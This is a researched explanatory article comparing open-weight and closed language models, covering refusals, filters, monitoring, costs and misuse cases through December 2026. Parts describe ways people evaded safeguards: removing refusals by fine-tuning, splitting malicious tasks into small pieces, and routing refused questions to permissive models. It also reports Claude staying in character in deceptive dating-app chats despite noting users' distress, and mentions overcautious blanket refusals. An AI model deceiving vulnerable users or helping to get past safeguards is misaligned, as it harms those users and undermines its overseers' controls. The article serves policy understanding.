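# Open-weight and commercially restricted language models: how useful their answers are, and the risks of releasing weights

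## What open-weight, restricted and uncensored models are

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. A developer trains the model by feeding it a vast amount of text and adjusting its billions or even trillions of internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions are good. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, describes weights as the learned parameters that, combined with a model's architecture, turn an input into an output. The weights are stored in files, and anyone who has those files, some freely available software and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's involvement.

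Some developers publish their models' weights. Others keep the weights on their own servers and let customers reach the model through an app or a paid interface for programmers (an API), where the company can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. The choice has become contentious as models have grown better at tasks such as finding flaws in software, because a developer cannot take back weights that thousands of people have copied. It also matters to people who just want an answer, since a company's service sometimes refuses questions that a downloaded model would answer.

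### The terms

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The term covers only the weights. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* explains that developers who publish weights typically keep the training data, code and methods private, so users cannot rebuild the model or check what went into it.

Open source is a stricter standard than open weight, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026), for example, calls Kimi K3 open source, while the model's developer, Moonshot AI, calls it "open weight". Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must also supply the weights, the code for training and running the model, and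 enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Most releases fail the data requirement. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the data information the definition requires. Fully open models, such as OLMo from the American research institute AI2, are a minority.

A closed model is one whose weights stay with its developer. The flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all closed.

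A restricted model declines some requests because its developer trained it to or because of usage controls. Usage controls are everything a provider does to limit use while it runs the model, namely filters, monitoring, account bans and withdrawal. A refusal is a reply that declines the request, wholly or in substance. An uncensored model is an open-weight model that seldom refuses, because its developer released it without refusal training or because someone altered it afterwards. The label concerns only refusals, so an uncensored model can still lack knowledge or give wrong answers, and its training data still shape what it writes.

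### Where a restriction can sit

Providers can limit a model at six points, from the choice of training text to the terms of the licence. Only the first two affect the weights.

The earliest way a developer can restrict a model is to leave material on a dangerous subject out of its training data, so that the model learns less about it. Moonshot AI, which is based in Beijing, did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model it announced in October 2026. It removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the exercises it used for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. According to Moonshot's figures in The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the finished model scored 81.0% on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version without the measures. Anyone who downloads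 the model also gets this restriction, because the weights themselves contain less of the knowledge. But the restriction is partial. The filtered model still outperformed its predecessor, and anyone with the weights, the missing data and enough computing power can train the model on that material.

The developer then gives the model refusal training, showing it requests it should decline and rewarding it for declining them. This behavior is stored in the weights, so a newly downloaded copy refuses much as the developer's own copy does. Fine-tuning, which is further training that changes how an existing model behaves, can weaken or remove these refusals. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats this as a basic difference between open-weight and restricted models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports the institute's concern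 that once weights are public, users can remove the safeguards, share the altered copies and run them without monitoring.

The provider can also give a model instructions through a system prompt, a text placed before every conversation that tells the model what role to play and which subjects to avoid. The system prompt is not part of the weights, so whoever runs a downloaded model decides whether to write one and what limits to set. In its launch notes, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI warns that the model may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when a request is ambiguous, and advises anyone who needs firm boundaries to set them in the system prompt.

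Filters are separate programs, often small models themselves, that read the question before the main model does or the answer before the user does. They can catch perfectly ordinary work. When Moonshot ran its in-house coding benchmark on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 10% of the tasks set off what Moonshot calls Sol's "cyber guard". Because filters stand outside the model, a provider can switch them off without retraining anything. American and British government testers compared Kimi K3 with closed US models whose system-level safeguards had been disabled, TechInformed reports, while the public versions kept theirs on. For the same reason, filters do not come with the download. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, tested K3 on Moonshot's own service, with the company's filter running, and then from the published weights on another company's machines, with no filter in front. (Agarwal also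 turned off the model's step-by-step reasoning in the second set-up, so the filter cannot account for every difference between the two.)

Monitoring and account bans only work if the provider can see the traffic. A company that hosts its own model can notice a customer building malware, close the account and tighten its safeguards the next day. It can also retire the model, and then every product built on it has to switch to another one. AI Central notes that this happened to customers when Anthropic withdrew two Claude models. A provider can do none of this to a copy on someone else's computer. If the developer of an open-weight model discovers a dangerous flaw, it can publish a better version but cannot recall the old one.

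Licence terms still apply after the download, at least on paper, and they often concern money and credit. According to the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, Moonshot's July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 requires a company with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name in its product. He reports that the Kimi K3 licence also requires a business selling access to models to sign a separate agreement once its revenue, together with that of its affiliates, passes $20 million over twelve months. Such terms constrain large firms with lawyers and a reputation, but hardly affect an anonymous individual. It is also uncertain whether they are legally valid and how far anyone can enforce them. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers weights, according to an analysis by the research firm RedMonk that appears in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*,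 and conventional open-source licences depend on copyright.

### Who holds the weights, and how much the model refuses

Whether a model's weights are public is a separate question from how much the model refuses to answer, though people tend to group "open" models with "uncensored" ones and "closed" models with "restricted" ones. A developer can publish the weights of a model it has trained to refuse many requests, and a company can keep its weights secret while letting the model answer nearly anything.

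| | Refuses much | Refuses little |
|---|---|---|
| **Only the developer holds the weights** | Claude Fable (Anthropic) | Grok (xAI) |
| **Anyone can download the weights** | gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) |

These placements are rough, because how much a model refuses depends on the subject and the version. The evidence on Claude Fable concerns computer security. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini complain that the model blocks anything related to security outright. They work for Hacktron, which sells AI security testing, so they have a commercial interest. They object more to hidden refusals than to open ones. In a hidden refusal, a closed model does a job worse without notice, and the customer cannot tell why.

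Kimi K3 is the opposite case on the same subject. TechInformed reports that during the government tests, K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) or to carry out offensive operations. K3 is not strictly an uncensored model. Altered versions of open-weight models, which their makers advertise as uncensored, belong in the same category as K3 and are even less restricted.

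OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow its safety policies by default, so it is among the more restrictive downloadable models unless someone modifies it. Grok's placement is the least certain of the four. When Elon Musk's company xAI launched it in 2023, it promised that Grok would answer questions other chatbots reject, but that was a marketing claim rather than a measured result, and xAI does block some requests. Closed providers also run trusted access programmes, which give vetted users such as security teams a less restricted version of a model. Those versions appear beside Grok in the table, although they are not available to the public.

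### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

OpenAI's GPT-2 was the first language model to set off a public argument about releasing weights. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 but published only the smallest of its four versions, because it worried that people might use the largest to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In 2020, with GPT-3, it stopped publishing weights and sold access through an API.

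Meta revived the open approach in February 2023, when it offered its first Llama model to researchers who applied for it. Within about a week, somebody had posted the files for anyone to take. That July, Meta let the public download Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial use. Llama 2 was far behind OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, scoring 39.9 against 75.7 on an average of four benchmarks of the period. The research firm SemiAnalysis calculated these averages, scaling each benchmark so that the best result of the era counted as 100.

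The gap narrowed suddenly in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in writing before it answers), four months after OpenAI announced its first. Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* reports that DeepSeek's app briefly passed ChatGPT afterwards to top Apple's download chart, and that Nvidia's shares lost almost 20%. Other Chinese firms followed, and by the end of the year Alibaba's Qwen had replaced Llama as the leading family of open models. OpenAI returned to open weights in August 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open language models since GPT-2. Meta, by contrast, did not release the weights of its later model, Muse Spark.

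Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. With 2.8 trillion weights, it was the largest open model yet, though Moonshot conceded that it still trailed the best closed models at the time, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The eleven-day wait was much shorter than GPT-2's nine months. RedMonk finds that delays between announcing a model and releasing its weights have been growing again, though now more for business reasons than for safety review.

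K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends running it on a cluster of 64 or more specialised chips. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a Mozilla chart on which the best open model that fits on a single server scores 52.6, 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 40, 23 points below. A good laptop can run Qwen 3.8 27B, a much smaller model. Anyone without a data centre who wants to use the largest open-weight models has to rent them from a hosting company, and seven providers were offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day the weights came out. A host sees its customers' traffic and can add its own filters, but a customer who dislikes one host's rules can use the same model through another, which isn't possible with a closed model.

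### How far open-weight models trail in December 2026

Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November, leads the open-weight field. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. For each model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high on the Progress Index, a scale from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that allows comparison over time. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was released on 1 December and scored 323, which put it 177 days behind on 3 December.

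This kind of lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights appeared. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at launch, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95, so the gap does not seem to be closing steadily.

Three months is at the short end of recent estimates. Epoch AI, a research group with its own composite index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months and says the difference in score is similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer in hacking skills. In *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI gives an October estimate that the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, is six to seven months behind the closed ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives a lag of six to seven months for Chinese AI as a whole.

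The choice of test strongly affects these comparisons. In October, Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 points on its main Intelligence Index, two more than Claude Fable 5.1. By late November, after the firm had changed the tests in the index, K3.1 Pro had 47 and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 had 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Part of the change came from the newer closed model and part from the revised index, which now includes a measure of how often models make things up. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that benchmarks generally overstate how good open models are, because closed models with similar scores tend to be more robust and more useful in practice. Raschka adds that the laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, in which case all of these estimated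 lags are too short.

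## The case for models without usage controls

People who choose an open-weight model usually accept that it is some months behind the best closed one. In return, if they run it themselves, they get a program that no company can watch, change or switch off. Some supporters argue that software on a person's own computer should obey that person. Others, mostly companies, argue that published weights make AI cheaper, more competitive and safer for everyone. The first argument is a defence of uncensored models, while the second applies just as well to an open-weight model that refuses many requests.

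### Software that obeys its owner

In *Uncensored Models* (2023), Eric Hartford, a former Microsoft software engineer, explains why he released several uncensored models. He started from models that other developers had fine-tuned on text written by ChatGPT, so those models had also learned ChatGPT's refusals. He gives the example of a puzzle about a spy who hides a message in the last letters of a list of quotations. The reply in the training data refuses to help on the grounds that espionage is unethical.

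His central reason is ownership: "It's my computer, it should do what I want." He compares the model with his toaster, car, lighter and knife, and holds the user responsible for whatever follows. His argument is also political. He thinks ChatGPT's values follow American popular culture and lean liberal, and that Republicans, Democrats, Christians and Muslims should each have a model of their own. He says anyone building such a model has to start from one without somebody else's values already in it. He also lists legitimate uses that refusals block, such as writing novels with murderers in them, erotic roleplay and asking about dangerous subjects out of curiosity.

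Hartford thinks a popular public chatbot should decline to explain bomb-making, and he accepts that refusals protect the company running it from legal and political trouble. His disagreement is over who should decide what a model refuses when it runs on a private machine.

The comparison with a toaster works well for the novelist, whose drafts affect nobody else, but less well for publishing a model. Hartford made his models available to anyone, and a person harmed by a stranger's copy never agreed to that. Cars are also a slightly odd comparison, since the law restricts who may drive. Hartford wanted to remove biased answers as well as refusals, and a reader asked in the comments how he could recognise bias without substituting his own.

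Erik Voorhees, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange ShapeShift, has since built a business on this position. He launched the chatbot service Venice in May 2024. Axios (2024) reported that the app did not censor answers and, according to the company, did not store questions. Voorhees wanted a separation of AI and state like that of church and state. In an interview with Chris (2025) for the website Bitcourier, he rejected safety objections, saying, "The mere creation of content is not harmful." He said that bad actors might later do harm with the content, but that this no more justified limiting speech with a machine than limiting speech with a pencil. The pencil comparison is weakest for output such as malware, which does damage directly when someone runs it.

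By July 2026 Venice had more than 3.5 million registered users and a valuation of $1 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Venice raises $65M at $1B valuation for private, uncensored AI* (2026). But Hartford's reasoning applies only loosely to its customers, because they do not own the computers that run the models. They are subject to Venice's rules instead of another company's. Venice now also passes questions to closed models, which are still trained to refuse some requests. Although Venice advertises uncensored answers, it says it has built in some safeguards against illegal activity.

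### The open letter of July 2026

The industry's argument reached a wide audience because the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open models in July 2026, after Kimi K3 had come close to the best American ones. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) describes the AI industry's opposition. The industry's main statement was *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter dated 24 July that Microsoft organised. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August. The list on Microsoft's site has about 270 names, including Nvidia, Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, which signed late.

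The signatories make four claims:

- Access: a start-up, university or public body can build on an advanced model without training one from scratch, and can save expensive frontier models for the problems that need them.
- Competition: when many firms can adapt and host the same model, they compete on chips, cloud services and applications as well as on the models themselves, and prices fall.
- Customer control: an organisation can keep its data, adapt the model and run it where it likes, without depending on one supplier.
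- Safety through inspection: outsiders can examine an open model's behaviour and repair its weaknesses, whereas a closed model can fail in ways nobody outside the company detects. Relying on a few closed models also creates single points of failure.

They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". The original developer loses control on release, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that a ban would still be the wrong response, partly because defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers'. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, did not sign. He also opposes a ban, but doubts that open weights make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers.

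The letter's signatories want the public to have the weights and expect outside researchers to develop safeguards for them, but the letter doesn't defend uncensored answers. Their claims all hold for OpenAI's gpt-oss, which refuses a lot by default. But the two camps overlap. Venice signed the letter, and so did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which, 404 Media reported, had earlier given Hartford a grant to continue his work.

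Many signatories also earn money from open models. Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that run them, and Together AI, Fireworks AI and Baseten charge customers for hosting them. OpenAI and Google sell closed models, so their support looks less self-interested, but Forlini suggests that OpenAI was worried about the government deciding which models companies may offer. She thinks everyone who spoke against the ban had a business interest in preventing it. That is a reason to check their claims, and much of the available data also comes from signatories, including Mozilla, Andreessen Horowitz, the Linux Foundation and the software company Vercel.

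### What users would save

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) gives the most detailed estimate of the savings, based on daily usage and prices for open and closed models on the OpenRouter marketplace from May to September 2025. Closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens (fragments of text roughly the length of a word), while open models cost $0.23, or 87% less. On GPQA, a test of PhD-level science questions, the open models that people used scored about 90% as high as the closed ones.

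Nagle and Yue attribute most of the price gap to competition between hosts. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5.

They then estimated how much customers would save by switching. For each week from June to August 2025, they checked whether each closed model had an open alternative that both scored higher on a benchmark and cost less. If so, they assumed that all of the closed model's traffic moved to the open one. Qwen 235B, for example, scored 0.75 on GPQA to GPT-4.1's 0.67 and cost $0.18 per million tokens against $2.00. Across four benchmarks and three ways of choosing the replacement, the median saving was 70.6% of customers' spending. In a market for paid access estimated at $35.1 billion in 2025, that would be $24.8 billion a year.

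The figure needs a good deal of caution. OpenRouter handles around 1% of the market or less, and Nagle and Yue call it "a very strong assumption" that the rest behaves in the same way. They also count only price and benchmark scores. They acknowledge that a customer may stay with a closed model because it makes fewer things up, because rewriting prompts for a new model is expensive, or because an established supplier offers legal recourse when something goes wrong. Public benchmarks may also flatter open models, a point that Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* makes again. (Interconnects signed the letter, so it has no obvious motive to flatter closed models.)

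A second calculation in the same paper is more damaging to the headline figure of $24.8 billion. Nagle and Yue estimated that if open models vanished and their users had to buy the cheapest closed models of equal quality, those users would pay only $350 million to $1.23 billion more a year. Closed developers sell cheap small models too, so customers could save some of the $24.8 billion by moving from an old closed model to a newer, cheaper one. The $24.8 billion is therefore closer to a measure of how far customers are from the best bargain than of what open weights are worth to them. Neither calculation includes the pressure that cheap open models probably put on closed models' prices.

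Customers have since moved toward open models. In Nagle and Yue's data, open models handled about 21% of OpenRouter's tokens and brought in 4% of the revenue. By mid-2026 they handled more than half of the tokens, according to @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差* (2026), which summarizes Mozilla's report on open-source AI. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports a similar change at Vercel, whose gateway also routes requests to many models. Open models' share of tokens there rose from 13% in April to 56% in August, while they accounted for 14% of spending.

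Companies can also save money by running models themselves, at least on a large scale. @IT reports that the payments company Stripe cut the cost of running its models by 73% when it began serving open ones on its own system, which handles 50 million requests a day. Stripe has the engineers for this, but many firms struggle. In a survey that SlashData ran with Mozilla in May 2026, 79% of developers who were adding AI features to their software used open models and 71% used closed ones. Only 51% of the open-model users had them in production, against 63% for closed models. Large enterprises were much more likely than small firms to have closed models in production (73% against 54%), but only slightly more likely to have open ones in production (57% against 53%).

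Mozilla blames missing tools and a lack of trust rather than the quality of the models. Its own survey doesn't entirely fit that explanation, because inadequate performance was the complaint that most separated developers who had given up on open models from those who had stayed with them.

It is also uncertain how long the cheap supply will last. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its short-term cost to a developer, so companies must be releasing weights for longer-term advantages. A company can stop if its strategy changes, as Meta did with Muse Spark. Closed developers also accuse some Chinese laboratories of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. If they are right, Artzi argues in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, open models rely largely on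 research that the closed laboratories paid for.

### Privacy

Someone who runs a model on their own computer does not have to send their questions to a provider, which could store them, leak them or hand them to a court. Venice's co-founder Jesse Proudman points out that people now ask chatbots about their health, legal problems and relationships, and that a single breach or subpoena could expose all of it. According to Mozilla, cost and privacy were developers' top two reasons for choosing a model.

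Institutions also benefit from the separation between the weights and the service. @IT reports that at least eight jurisdictions have restricted hosted AI services, and that companies have responded by banning a service while running the same developer's weights on their own systems. A Māori broadcaster in northern New Zealand trains a Māori-language speech model under a licence that keeps the data from the recordings within the community.

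Nagle and Yue found that people at some organisations wrongly believed foreign agents could intercept questions put to a foreign-trained model, even when it ran on local machines.

Privacy is weaker, though, when a hosting service runs the model, as is usual with the largest ones. Some users of open models give up a little privacy for lower prices on OpenRouter, which offers discounts to those who agree to share anonymised data about their prompts. Venice says that it keeps no logs and stores conversations on the user's device, but these are the company's own assurances.

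### Protection from withdrawal

The best recent example of this benefit is the loss of Claude Fable 5. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not tell users' nationalities in real time, so it cut off everyone. Businesses that had built products on Fable lost it without warning, @IT reports, and the model did not return until 1 July. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, cites the episode to argue that customers need to be free to leave any supplier.

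Such an order could not have reached a copy on a customer's own machine. A local copy also works without a connection, and farmers in East Africa use one to diagnose cassava disease in fields with no signal. Customers who rent the model from a host get less protection. They can move to another host if one drops the model, but a government could order every host in its territory to stop offering it, and a ban on Chinese models might have taken that form. If the developer stops publishing new models, even a customer who holds the weights is left with one that gradually falls behind.

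### Research that needs the weights

The signatories' claim about inspection has the least evidence. They cite no study in which outside researchers found and repaired a flaw that the developer had missed. Still, the audit of Kimi K3 described earlier shows the kind of work they mean, and the auditor did not need Moonshot's permission to test the published weights. Researchers can also repeat such a test on the same model years later, which they cannot do with a closed model once the company has retired it.

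The government testers mentioned earlier also examined closed US models, so publication isn't the only way to get this access. But open weights give it to people without an invitation, which matters most to academics and small groups that a company would have little reason to admit. Even with the weights, inspection is incomplete without the training data. Nagle and Yue left the value of this research and of fine-tuning out of their estimate, and noted that nobody had yet measured either.

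### What people use open models for

If users chose open models mainly to escape refusals, we would expect their usage to show it. The best public evidence is *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), which analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter. The researchers work for OpenRouter and for Andreessen Horowitz, one of its investors. Roleplay, a category covering interactive stories, character chat, games and adult material, made up about 52% of the tokens that went through open models in the second half of 2025. Programming came second, with 15% to 20%. For Chinese open models, roleplay made up 33%, and programming and technology together made up 39%.

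Aubakirova and colleagues think roleplay is popular on open models partly because content filters constrain them less. That is plausible and fits Hartford's list of blocked uses, but they can't confirm it because they saw only category labels, not the conversations or refusals. Closed models still served 42% of roleplay tokens in late 2025, down from about 70% in May, so much roleplay evidently doesn't need an uncensored model. Some users may choose open models because they want long conversations at a low price.

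The labels are rough. Software classified a random sample of about 0.25% of prompts, reading at most the first 1,000 characters of each. The sample came only from users who had agreed to share data, so it excludes the most privacy-minded customers.

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), a later analysis of OpenRouter data, again found that open-weight models lean towards programming and roleplay, and closed ones towards technology. The exact shares from 2025 are probably out of date, because the platform has changed a lot since then. Its monthly traffic grew about 18-fold in the eleven months from September 2025, according to Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques*, and Chinese models accounted for nearly two thirds of it in July 2026. The state newspaper Global Times reported in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* that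 the five most-used models in the week of 5 to 11 October were all Chinese.

Journal du Net also warns that OpenRouter is far from the whole market, because many companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. None of these counts include people who run a model on their own computer, to whom Hartford's argument applies most directly.

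## The case for usage controls and testing before release

People who worry about misuse defend restrictions on hosted models because a company that runs its own model can watch for harm and act on what it finds. Once weights are published, nobody can see what people ask the model on their own computers or take the model away. Many of the same people therefore also want someone to test the most capable models before release.

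### What a provider can do

Refusal training deals with one request at a time, and a lot of misuse looks harmless when each request is viewed alone. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to find goods with both civilian and military uses for Russian customers. Anthropic found this hard to catch because each request, for a price quote or a tender document, seemed mundane. In another, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian operator, but the safeguards worked less well when the operator split the work into small pieces. Someone has to review activity across the whole account to detect this kind of misuse.

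Providers therefore add several safeguards beyond the model's own refusals. For its stronger models, Anthropic lists real-time filters, later review of traffic, limits on who gets access, payments to people who report flaws, and a team that investigates suspicious users.

A public chatbot also reaches children and people in a crisis. The provider can often identify them only from what they write, so it can't easily set separate rules for them. This is a good reason for a public service to be more cautious than a program on an adult's laptop, and Hartford, who makes uncensored models, accepts a similar argument.

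One case in Anthropic's report supports monitoring more than refusals, because it shows how hard it is to protect such users from inside a conversation. A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps and told customers that everyone on them was human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 invented people in conversations with at least 25,000 real ones. Some customers disclosed serious illness or acute distress. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude noted the harm in its private reasoning but stayed in character. Each exchange looked like ordinary roleplay, and the deception and the charges for messages were not visible from inside it. Anthropic could see the accounts together and banned them.

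A provider can also correct its mistakes for every user at once. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why the company launched Claude Fable 5 with a filter that sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic had concluded that Fable could give a would-be weapon maker help unavailable elsewhere. Harmful and useful requests are also hard to tell apart in biology. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. Anthropic knew the filter would frustrate legitimate users, but the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months.

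In August 2026 the developer retrained the filter, which cut the number of biology questions passed to the weaker model by about 85% in its own tests. Questions about symptoms or lab results should now mostly reach the stronger model, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker one. A developer that publishes weights cannot make this kind of correction to copies people have already downloaded.

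The last power is withdrawal, and the loss of Fable in June can also be seen as an example of its use. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* traces the loss to a warning from Amazon, which told White House officials about a way around the model's safeguards. The government's order also covered Mythos, Fable's more powerful relative. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Even if Anthropic was right, the episode shows that a government can have a hosted model withdrawn quickly.

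Central control has drawbacks for users too. When Fable first launched, Anthropic downgraded requests without telling the user if it suspected them of distillation. Researchers protested that this misled them and held back open-source work. Anthropic apologised and made the downgrades visible.

The controls can also fail without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers an August 2026 report in which Anthropic admitted that its biology filters had not run on contractors' traffic for eleven months. Roughly 50,000 people had this unfiltered access, and many of the vendors that vetted them did so poorly. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the records that would have alerted reviewers.

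Anthropic then had a model read every message people had sent through those platforms in the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate safety tests. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company could check only because it still had the transcripts. It added that the discovery made it more likely that other, unknown gaps existed.

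### The biological research that Anthropic found

The most serious cases in Anthropic's misuse report concern biology. Anthropic believed that no private company had previously published evidence that people might be using its platform to develop biological weapons. It described five cases from 2026 without naming the institutions or countries.

The first case began in May, when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed gain-of-function research on the chikungunya virus, which means altering the virus to give it a new or stronger property. Such work can lead to vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company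 does not offer it. It banned the accounts, worked with partners to shut down the network behind them, and informed other AI companies and governments.

The platform's operator returned within days. They had already built a way to send a competitor's model the questions Claude would refuse, and later expanded it to route biology questions to more permissive models.

In the second case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models limited the researcher to two of its weakest, and Anthropic estimates that the help those models gave was mainly clerical. This is the report's best evidence that the filters reduce harm, although it relies on Anthropic's judgement of its own product.

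The filters blocked much less in the other three cases. Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on poxviruses in about an hour, and the filter did not block it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. The last two researchers were redesigning venoms and toxins, largely for medical purposes. The filter mostly did not block their work, because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons, not to cover new compounds. The company concluded that no filter can reliably detect intent in such work, and that it should offer its most advanced biological abilities only through trusted access programmes.

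This evidence supports the claim that scientists with state or military connections are hiding their identities to use Claude for work that could help a weapons programme, but it doesn't prove that anyone was building a weapon. Anthropic says that the people involved are working scientists and doesn't assert that they meant harm. Its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, told Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the company does not know whether the chikungunya research was for military use. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who read the report before publication, went further, calling the cases examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. When Anthropic checked 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

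CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that the disclosure was possible partly because Claude is a closed system. If the chikungunya researchers had run an open-weight model on their own machines, its developer would have had no blocked request to investigate and no account to ban. In a partly similar case from the report, a consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system for the state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but this had no effect on the finished system, which runs on a local model on its owner's premises.

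Providers of closed models cannot see everything their users do either. The chikungunya platform reached Claude through services that retain no data, which hid the content of its requests. It also switched to more permissive models, which weakens the case for restricting any one product, since a determined user can take a refused question elsewhere. Supporters of regulation conclude that the rules should cover every capable model. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman quoted by Common Dreams, complained that the country was relying on companies to block weapons of mass destruction "voluntarily".

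### Amodei's argument about weights

In a post that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, three days after the industry's open letter, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good", since they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them.

His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military superiority or repression. He argues that open weights are irrelevant to this danger, because the most dangerous model might be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services.

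His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend. Here he does think open weights are riskier, whichever country the model comes from, because it is very difficult to put guardrails on them or monitor their use, and the developer cannot withdraw them after release.

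A ban on Chinese models for American businesses would not help with either fear, in Amodei's view, because the people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposes three other measures:

- Stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
- Act against industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese laboratories get closer to the best American models than their chips would otherwise allow.
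- Require safety tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

He would exempt less capable models entirely, including those from start-ups and universities. He wants testing to settle whether open models are more dangerous and whether developers can reduce the danger. He mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training methods that might make open weights safer. He accepts that testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to agree. He thinks it might, because AI-assisted biological weapons threaten China too.

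The proposal depends heavily on where the threshold is set and what happens after a bad test result, and Amodei specifies neither. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander calls the "public good" statement ambiguous, because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If that is right, the best open models may soon not be among those Amodei praises. A closed model that tests badly could still be sold with filters and monitoring. An open one would need safeguards that survive in the weights, so a single standard for both could in effect ban the strongest open models.

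### Who shares the concern

Many people agree that released weights are riskier, but they disagree about what to do. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards in open-weight models are "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them. The blogger thezvi titled a section of *AI #179 Part 2* "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". Weber wants companies to limit models with advanced biological skills to trusted researchers, which is hard to do if the weights are published.

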